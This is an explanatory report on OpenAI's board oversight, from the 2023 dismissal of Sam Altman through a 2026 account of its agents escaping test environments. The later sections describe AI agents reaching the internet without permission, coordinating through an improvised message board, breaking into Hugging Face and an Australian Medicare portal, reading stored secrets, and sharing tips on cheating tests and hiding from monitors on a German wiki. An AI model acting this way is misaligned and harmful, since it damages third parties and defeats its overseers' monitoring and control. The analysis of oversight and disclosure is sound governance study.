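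Witnesses disagree about what happened next. Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the safety board, and that Altman had told the directors it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. Murati testified that she made sure the model went through the safety board as a precaution. Her account is probably more reliable because she handled the matter herself, and Toner may never have heard about the review. If Murati is right, her caution kept the review from being skipped, and the remaining problem is a false statement about a lawyer's opinion. Kwon's message is also consistent with a misunderstanding between him and Altman, although Murati didn't describe it that way.

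The last complaint began with a paper that Toner co-wrote in October 2023, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman told her he was worried about it because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner said in the podcast that he then lied to other directors to push her off the board. According to TechCrunch, McCauley testified that Altman had misled another director by claiming that McCauley intended to remove Toner.

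Like Altman, Sutskever objected to the paper. He testified that he had found it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that at one point he had told Altman he supported removing her. But a chief executive who wants a director removed can argue for it openly. A false report of a colleague's view is the one kind of misinformation that directors can check without the company's help, because they can call each other.

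Farrow and Marantz report two more things that the directors apparently learned late. First, in the autumn of 2023, Altman began pursuing a plan for Gulf states to pay for huge chip factories and data centres. A board member told Farrow and Marantz that, as far as this person knew, this all happened without the board's knowledge. Second, Altman had a private understanding from OpenAI's early years that he would resign as chief executive if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. All three men confirmed that it existed, and Brockman called it informal. It meant that two employees believed they held a power that belonged to the board.

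### How the directors found out

Very little of this reached the directors through official briefings. They learned about India from a passing remark and about ChatGPT from social media. After GPT-4's release in 2023, Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, emailed members of the board that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission". McCauley wrote to her colleagues that the board should increase its scrutiny.

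Most of the written evidence came from Murati through Sutskever. In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever discussed Altman privately with the three independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots to support his claims. Sutskever assembled a memo and, on its first page, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati.

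Published accounts disagree about the length of Sutskever's memos. At his deposition in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed to Musk's lawyer that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. Farrow and Marantz write of about seventy pages. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* probably explains the difference. The 52-page memo was about Altman, and Sutskever wrote a separate memo about Brockman, which he also sent to the directors. Farrow and Marantz appear to count both, which would make the Brockman memo a little under 20 pages.

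Sutskever took unusual precautions to keep his memos secret. Some of the images in them were photographs taken with a mobile phone, apparently so that nothing would show up on company devices. He sent the memos by email that disappears after reading, because he feared a leak. He sent nothing to Altman, a fellow director, and explained in his deposition that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The directors who accused Altman of withholding information from the board were therefore also hiding their discussions from two of its members. They had a better reason for secrecy than most people do, but it prevented them from openly questioning staff or asking the company for records.

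It also meant that hardly anyone checked the memos. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, and he never asked that executive about it. He didn't speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo either. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, he said he didn't know. He also said he had once thought he knew whether Altman opposed the review. He told the lawyer that second-hand knowledge "is an invitation for further investigation". His memo suggested that the directors talk to several named colleagues, but he couldn't say whether anyone had.

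Sutskever, who was himself a director, had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year without formally raising his serious doubts with the board. He considered removal unfeasible while most of the directors were obviously friendly with Altman, but then several directors left for unrelated reasons. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive tells a board less as it becomes less friendly to him. Sutskever's testimony suggests that the people around a chief executive may do the opposite and speak up only once they think the board will act.

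### Why the board lost within five days

Nobody challenged the directors' right to dismiss Altman. They fired him on a Friday, and by the following Tuesday he had an agreement to return, because almost everyone the company depended on had threatened to leave.

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and learned of the dismissal moments before it happened. "I couldn't get anything out of anybody," its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said later. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to close a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares for millions of dollars. Within hours, it put the deal on hold and indicated that it would probably invest only if Altman returned. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. Nearly all of the roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board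 to resign and for Altman to return, according to Good Morning America.

Throughout, the directors said almost nothing about their reasons. Farrow and Marantz report that they were following legal advice. Specific examples would also have pointed to Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence and was now interim chief executive. But their silence hurt them. Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor who sat on Microsoft's board, called around to find out what Altman had done, looking for embezzlement or sexual harassment, and found neither. Meanwhile, Altman's advisers told people that a group of activists worried about AI had staged a coup, and McCauley testified about reports that Altman and Brockman were telling employees much the same by phone.

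The logic of unravelling, in which people treat silence as bad news, helps to explain why this went so badly. OpenAI's staff and investors knew the directors had reasons, because the directors had just acted on them. As days passed without an example, it became more natural to suppose that the directors didn't have a good one. Everybody could see in November 2023 that the directors were leaving something out, whereas in December 2022 Altman could leave things out without the directors knowing.

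The board then lost the support of its own witnesses. The directors had relied heavily on what Murati had told them, but she pressed them for a fuller justification and wanted Altman to stay. She testified that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She and Sutskever both signed the letter. Sutskever told the court that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

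At a meeting that weekend, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible as a statement of a nonprofit director's duty, since the board existed to put the mission first, but it was very unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and savings were at stake. Toner later described the choice as either "Control Z", meaning undoing the dismissal, or letting the company fall apart. She, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and only D'Angelo stayed.

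The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* that the dismissal would have held if Murati, Sutskever and the directors had explained themselves from the start. That may be too hopeful. None of the board's examples would have looked like a crime, and employees who stood to lose a large payout had a strong reason to find them unconvincing. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. Still, by the Sunday the board was already losing, so an explanation would have done it little harm. A board that dismisses a chief executive for withholding information needs to decide beforehand what it can tell everyone else.

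### A review with no written report

The departing directors agreed to leave only if there was an independent inquiry. Altman at first resisted one, according to two people he spoke to, though he denies it. He also had a say in who would run it. In a text to Nadella, he proposed a board of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former Harvard president Larry Summers, "and then bret handles the investigation". Taylor and Summers joined the board and formed a committee for the inquiry. OpenAI (2023) announced that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale.

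WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of roughly 800 words. The firm found that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a "breakdown in trust", not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board declared full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

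The lawyers found that the old board's public statement, including the line about candour, "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. Taylor told reporters that the board had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But the statement could accurately describe the directors' reasons even if they were mistaken about Altman. OpenAI's summary contains no finding on whether he misled them about ChatGPT, India or anything else.

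The conclusion about safety is compatible with what Toner and McCauley say. They complained that they couldn't trust what they heard about whether models had been reviewed, not that a particular model was dangerous. A board that can't trust that information doesn't know whether it has a safety problem.

Farrow and Marantz found that WilmerHale's lawyers never wrote a report, although news reports at the time said they had submitted one. People involved in the inquiry told Farrow and Marantz that the firm gave its findings orally to Taylor and Summers, partly on the advice of the two men's personal lawyers. Taylor said that, given the oral briefings, there was "no need for a formal written report". Companies sometimes avoid written reports to limit what they might later have to hand over in court. Wells Fargo's directors had at least as much reason to fear lawsuits, but they published a detailed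 report.

Accounts differ on who heard the findings. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called this "an absolute, outright lie". OpenAI's announcement fits the second account a little better, because it describes WilmerHale briefing the committee and the committee making a recommendation to the full board, and it mentions only the committee as knowing the findings. Someone could still have briefed the other directors separately.

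If some directors did not hear the lawyers' findings themselves, they relied on a colleague's recommendation when they voted to return their chief executive to the board. The lack of a document also affects later directors. Under Delaware law a director can demand to see the company's records, but that right doesn't help if nobody wrote the findings down. A director who joins OpenAI's nonprofit in 2027 and wants to know what the lawyers concluded will have to ask Taylor and Summers what they remember, and Summers has since resigned.

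People also disagree about the quality of the inquiry. Six people close to it told Farrow and Marantz that it seemed designed to limit transparency, and one employee said the investigators cared only about the events of November, not Altman's record of honesty. Some of the lawyers answered that it was independent and comprehensive and "followed the facts wherever they led". Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence but felt too far removed to judge the investigation. When the review ended, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, so an employee who wants to report a breach may no longer have to approach a director in person.

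### The evidence in Musk v. Altman

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. His lawyers used the events of 2023 to argue that the nonprofit's board had lost control of the company and to attack Altman's credibility.

In video testimony shown to the jury, McCauley said she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined in 2018, but that it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra. Toner testified that Altman had not given the directors candid and complete information about safety risks. She also said the Deployment Safety Board's methods became "less slapdash" over time, but that she still worried about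 its fragility.

Murati gave the most damaging answer, about GPT-4 Turbo, and the most qualified account. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when lawyers asked whether she had found Altman candid by the autumn of 2023, she said "Not always". But she described her criticism as "completely management related". Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever, who appeared in person, confirmed that he had written the memo and later signed the letter for Altman's return.

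When Altman took the stand on 12 May, Musk's lawyers questioned him about his former colleagues' testimony. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he replied, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He had conceded a little more in his interviews with Farrow and Marantz, where he attributed some of the criticism to a tendency, especially early in his career, to avoid conflict too much. That would explain telling two executives different things about their jobs, but it is harder to see how it explains telling one of them that a lawyer had waived a safety review.

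David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk's side as a paid expert, at $1,500 an hour, on how nonprofit boards should work. He told the jury that a board could not accept a chief executive who released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told people that it didn't need one, even if the model turned out to be safe. He said that failing to give the board complete and reliable information was also unacceptable. Schizer was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of events, but the jury had heard the day before that Murati had sent the model for review. That evidence may weaken his point about the missing review, but it doesn't affect his point about false statements.

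OpenAI defeated Elon Musk's lawsuit on 18 May 2026, when nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that he had brought his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late. He had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

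The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman had been candid with his board. A verdict for Musk might not have decided the second point either. His claims concerned the use of a charity's assets, and he could have won or lost them whether or not Altman was honest with his directors. The verdict therefore neither confirms nor refutes what Toner, McCauley and Murati said about Altman.

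The trial improved the evidence. Before it, most of the complaints rested on a podcast and on what unnamed people had told journalists. Several witnesses have now repeated them under penalty of perjury, and OpenAI's lawyers could question those witnesses. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned Sutskever, his answers showed that much of his memo came from one person. Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo was the strongest, because she was describing her own conversation and Kwon's written reply supported her.

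### Was it only a management quarrel?

Many people who know the case well think that oversight had little to do with the attempt to remove Altman. Mowshowitz calls it mostly a dispute about lying and management, with ordinary business issues behind it and AI safety playing a small part. WilmerHale's conclusions and Murati's description of her own complaints support this view. Much of Sutskever's memo concerns who had promised which job to whom. One section says that Altman set Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, against each other, allegedly by telling them conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever therefore had a personal grievance as well as a concern about the board.

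Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, went further in Altman's defense, writing that history would show him to be "no more flawed than anyone" and more virtuous than most. Sue Yoon, a former director, told Farrow and Marantz that Altman could convince himself of his own shifting sales pitches, but was not a Machiavellian villain. She harshly criticized the directors who opposed him, whom she considered too inexperienced for the fight. Farrow and Marantz are hard on Altman, but they write that the memos contain no single conclusive piece of evidence, only an accumulation of incidents that a reader might dismiss individually.

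This reading explains the executives' behaviour well, including why Murati wanted Altman to manage better rather than leave, and why she and Sutskever changed sides so quickly when the company seemed about to collapse. It explains the independent directors' behaviour less well, because McCauley and Toner had no jobs at OpenAI to protect and had been asking about safety approvals since December 2022, long before Sutskever's memo. Mowshowitz thinks Altman has a severe problem with lying, and doesn't offer his reading as a defence of him.

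The two explanations also depend on each other. A chief executive who tells different colleagues different things will probably treat his directors the same way, and directors who stop believing him lose their main source of information, including on safety. The board also got much of its evidence because of the quarrel. Murati had collected screenshots because Altman was making her job harder, and Sutskever passed them on because he wanted Altman removed. If the three had got along, the independent directors would have had little evidence in November 2023 beyond Leike's email, an employee's aside and whatever documents Toner had thought to ask for.

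## OpenAI in 2026: how news of its agents' break-ins reached overseers

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 had learned much of what they knew from passing remarks and screenshots. Two years later OpenAI's nonprofit gained more formal powers over the company, and these were seriously tested within nine months. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their isolated test environments, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Agents are models that work through long tasks by running software themselves.) Some of OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble eight weeks before the company told the public. OpenAI has not made clear when the directors responsible for safety heard about them.

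### What the attorneys general obtained in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its operating company into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, reviewed each one in September 2026.

Under the agreements, the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees how the company develops and releases models, and can require it to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. The company also promised the SSC a contractual right to approve actions that affect safety and security. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained which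 actions count, so outsiders can't tell whether restarting a suspended test, for example, would need the committee's approval.

The committee's rights to information are more limited. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, attends the company's board meetings as an observer, where he hears only what the executives tell the directors. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and leaders of both organizations must meet regularly with the attorneys general's offices. None of the 20 commitments listed by Not For Private Gain requires the company to tell the committee about an incident within a set time.

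Kolter testified about the committee's work in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026. He said it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Many other times, he said, it had asked for more data before its final review, which also caused delays. He reported no pushback from the company. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers, although the dates and reasons for the delays are not public.

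The delays Kolter described came before a release, when OpenAI needs the committee's answer. That gives the committee an occasion to ask questions and some leverage to get replies. A model that OpenAI never intends to release creates no such occasion. The model that did most of the damage in July was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

The SSC's members are also part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and in early September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant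 to play down the committee.

In early September, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two of them, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. OpenAI announced their appointment on 21 July, the same day it admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The overlap raises an obvious question of loyalty. It lets the shared directors hear everything the company's board hears, but it doesn't help them learn what that board misses. Altman is the only director who works at the company.

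OpenAI appointed a second nonprofit-only director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, on 9 September. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page published a year after the agreements, the appointment met the attorneys general's minimum requirement about six weeks before the deadline. The campaigners suspect it was a publicity move during an uproar over safety. Whatever the motive, a director who understands how people train and test models is better able to notice what a briefing leaves out.

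### Eight weeks of warning signs

On the day Kolter testified, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs left a note in a shared software service, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but they could now exchange messages through the service.

The table below draws mainly on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

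| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note | Apparently nobody |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team, which saw some of this and some of the messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashes the service, and responders find that an intruder had gained administrator control | The leaders of incident response |
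| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | Whoever approved the restart |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent | The public, without learning whose agent it was |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI's security team, then Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | The public; OpenAI says it is briefing the SSC |
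| 5 August | OpenAI researchers describe the earlier breach of its own systems | A security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes the May and June warning signs | The public |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 secrets stored there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

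In the technical report, OpenAI says the staff who responded on 27 June linked the suspicious activity to a hacking test in which agents were using the service as an improvised message board. OpenAI also writes that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. If both statements are right, people inside the company had noticed the board twice, but the information was lost several levels below any director and had not reached the leaders handling the July incident. However, OpenAI may have described the June alert with knowledge it gained later.

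The July response was competent but limited. Staff took the compromised service offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and reported a flaw to the software's maker on 6 July. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board, which was the most obvious sign that the agents were cooperating. The agents had started another board by 8 July.

OpenAI then failed to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't realise its agents were responsible for another three days. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

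Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that some agents first used hijacked user accounts on Hugging Face in May. OpenAI confirms that agents used other people's publicly exposed credentials on the site that month. It says that the activity of 26 May came from unrelated research, and that it has no evidence of a link to the July attack. That may well be true, but someone who had put the May reports together would have known that OpenAI's agents were sometimes accessing systems they shouldn't.

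Shutting everything down also took longer than OpenAI's first statements implied. On 28 July the company said it had deactivated the research prototype after the incident. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, found from OpenAI's disclosures that it discovered a last copy of a model still running on 29 July. If this was the same prototype, a director who relied on the 28 July statement would have been misinformed, though its writer probably believed it.

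### The employees' emails

Two employees had warned top executives months before the attack, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026). In emails the newspaper's reporters saw, the employees worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

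The emails concerned a weakness in monitoring. Nothing in the published extracts suggests that the employees knew agents were already breaking out, so the emails don't prove that executives knew about the break-ins. But the employees were right about the weakness. OpenAI did not run its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on the tests behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

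In 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. Brockman and Stuckey are not directors. If the employees are right, Altman, the only director who worked at OpenAI, was not following security closely, and the other directors had no colleague on the board who was.

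A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that OpenAI takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also conceded that the company needed to improve its security faster. Some of the complaints date from before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). In October, three researchers dismissed by OpenAI said it had punished them for speaking out about safety, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

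Even a well-run company gets many warnings, and most aren't followed by a disaster, so an executive could honestly have judged that these two employees were too cautious. That would be a weaker reason for not telling the SSC, whose job is to weigh safety against the launch schedule. Nobody has established whether the committee saw the emails.

### The German wiki and the Australian portal

OpenAI named Hugging Face as a victim within a day of tracing the attack to its own agents. In other cases it took much longer to disclose the break-in, or let others disclose it first.

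For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming, to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) says that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. The researchers found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses connected with OpenAI, so they think employees had found out and shut the agents down.

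Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured the employees, which doesn't fully answer a complaint about executives. The company did not say when it had learned of the episode, and argued instead that the AI industry has no agreed standard for disclosing this kind of misbehaviour.

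After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer their questions. OpenAI did send a report about the wiki to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules on serious incidents, but the Commission would not say when it received the report.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

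The most important question about the three-month gap is how much of it came after OpenAI knew of the breach. If OpenAI found the breach in September while going through old records, it had failed to monitor its agents but then reported promptly. If it knew in July, it left a government unaware of a breach for two months. The company wrote on 28 July that its review was finding a small number of cases in which models had used exposed credentials on other services, and it promised to notify the owners. The statement does not identify the cases found by then.

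### OpenAI's explanation and its reforms

OpenAI's main explanation is that people saw the signs without understanding them. On 26 August, it wrote in a technical report that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying post that they "should have". In the post, it also admitted weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

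OpenAI also says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it miscategorized the events. The company explains that it first saw the attack mainly as a security matter, because the agents had compromised a whole platform, but later concluded that the underlying problem was models using forbidden means to solve hard tasks. How staff categorize an event can affect who hears about it. They will probably report a security problem to the security team and close the hole, but they have more reason to tell safety researchers and the board if they see a model escaping its developer's control, even if the damage so far is small.

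OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. When a severe alert arrives, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all tests and training where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It paused part of its training too, which set back its research considerably.

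These changes address what went wrong on 27 June, when on-call staff let the test go on. They do less to keep the directors informed, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no deadline for telling the SSC and the company's post of 26 August does not add one.

Earlier in September, OpenAI had published several more incidents and a process for disclosing them. Late that month it disclosed that its new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and that a review had found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed at the time. It paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. Fortune counted 19 published cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June.

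### What the Safety and Security Committee knew

The first public sign of the committee's involvement was the disclosure of 21 July, in which OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the SSC on new controls over its infrastructure "and their impact". The controls slowed research, so the committee was at least hearing about a trade-off between safety and speed. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) shows that by 24 July the company was also saying that the SSC was overseeing its review of the attack. On 28 July OpenAI added that it would go over the completed review with the committee.

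OpenAI has published much less about the weeks before. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the attack. The public record also does not show whether the committee knew about the restart on 7 July, the employees' emails or the German wiki before journalists wrote about them.

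The restructuring agreements provide one way to find out, because they require the company to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. OpenAI had not published the first report by early September 2026, but it was not yet due, as the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. Not For Private Gain asked the company to use the report to explain how it had kept the SSC informed of each incident and what the committee did in response. The agreements don't appear to require that much detail, so a report could meet the obligation without answering these questions.

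### Did anyone hide it?

For the period up to 19 July, the evidence mostly suggests that the people in charge didn't understand what was happening. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer, which it would hardly have done if it had known that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents were also stealing OpenAI's secrets, which no executive would have tolerated for the sake of a launch date. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also got into other organisations' systems during tests, so a developer can evidently miss such break-ins unintentionally.

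OpenAI was also losing some of the people who might have recognised the pattern. Its head of safety systems announced that he was leaving days before the attack. The company had broken up its Preparedness team shortly before, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

Nguyen and colleagues think the focus on what the agents did lets managers off too lightly. In their timeline, OpenAI ignored the signs in May, overrode the alert in June and then chose to resume the tests. They are right that people made each of these decisions. But "overrode" is a strong word for on-call staff advising that a test needn't stop, and a poor decision by a junior employee at a weekend is different from a choice by executives to keep a committee in the dark. (27 June was a Saturday.)

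The evidence of deliberate silence is stronger for the weeks after 20 July. By then the whole company knew that its agents could break into other organisations' systems, so anyone who learned about the wiki would have found it hard to think it trivial. If OpenAI knew about the wiki when the two congressmen asked about similar cases, its refusal to answer kept a relevant fact from them. But these were choices about what to tell Congress and the public, and OpenAI could have made them while telling the SSC everything.

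The employees' emails suggest a third possibility. The executives may have had nothing alarming to tell the SSC in June partly because they had turned down the monitoring that would have detected an escape. Executives who decline to monitor a test never get a bad result, and as in Dye's model, outsiders can't tell them apart from executives who are hiding one. The directors could still have asked which tests ran without monitors, and the answer would have been useful even if nobody at OpenAI yet knew about an escape.

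Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, thinks the emails are enough to show that management should go, and that the board should be liable if it does nothing (*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). But if the warnings never reached the directors, shareholders would struggle to show the bad faith that Delaware law requires.

A few documents would show much more clearly what happened:

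- The log of the 27 June alert would show who received it, and whether those people used the words "message board" at the time. The approval for the 7 July restart would show what the person who gave it had read.
- Dated papers for the SSC would show when it first heard of the escapes. They would be especially useful alongside the scores from the same hacking tests. If the scores reached the committee within days and the warning signs didn't, slow paperwork would be a poor explanation.
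- Drafts of briefings would be the best evidence of intent, as they were at Wells Fargo.
- The date of OpenAI's report to the European Commission would give the latest day on which the company could have learned about the wiki.

Investigators may get some of these. The attorneys general of California and Alabama have subpoenaed OpenAI, a Senate subcommittee has opened an inquiry, and on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about the company's safety incidents. Investigators will find less if executives mainly briefed the SSC orally, as WilmerHale's lawyers did when they reported on Altman's dismissal.

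## Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic: what they could see and say

Nine days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, it let three outside researchers into its offices to study what the agents had done. Two worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control. Outside evaluators can tell the public what they found, which directors seldom do. But they need the company's permission to get in, and they negotiate with it over what they may see and publish.

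GovAI's September 2026 paper, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, examines seven questions about how to design such agreements, including scope, duration, disclosure and escalation. How far a reader can trust an evaluator's report depends mainly on who chose the subject, how long the evaluators stayed, which records and staff they could reach, what the company could cut or delay, and whether the reader can tell that something is missing.

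### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and the investigators planned a two-day visit, starting on the evening of 29 July. OpenAI then invited them back on 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August. The findings came out on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

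OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the evidence came from 7 July or later, so the investigators mostly studied a single week. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely follow a list METR had published the day before, with questions such as how the agents reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out some of METR's other questions, such as how training had produced the behaviour and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern.

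It also ruled out everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated. The on-call staff's advice on 27 June that the test need not stop fell within the agreed dates but outside the seven questions, as did the question of whether anyone had told the SSC. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the outsiders' report at 91 pages and OpenAI's, published the same day, at 37. The longer report was about the agents, and the outsiders had no mandate to find out how news of them travelled through the company. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand and didn't check its claims, so neither report confirms the other.

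The extra visits gave the investigators a much fuller record. At first they had about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in. That method works well for reconstructing an attack, but it can miss agents that used the secret message board without attacking anyone. The investigators pointed out the gaps in a private report. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main board, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test the new set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

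On their third visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept turning up in the agents' messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that had given the others hundreds of assignments. They had thought it meant a phase in one of the agents' joint projects. If they had gone home after the two days originally planned, they would probably still have thought so and missed a leading organiser of the agents' work.

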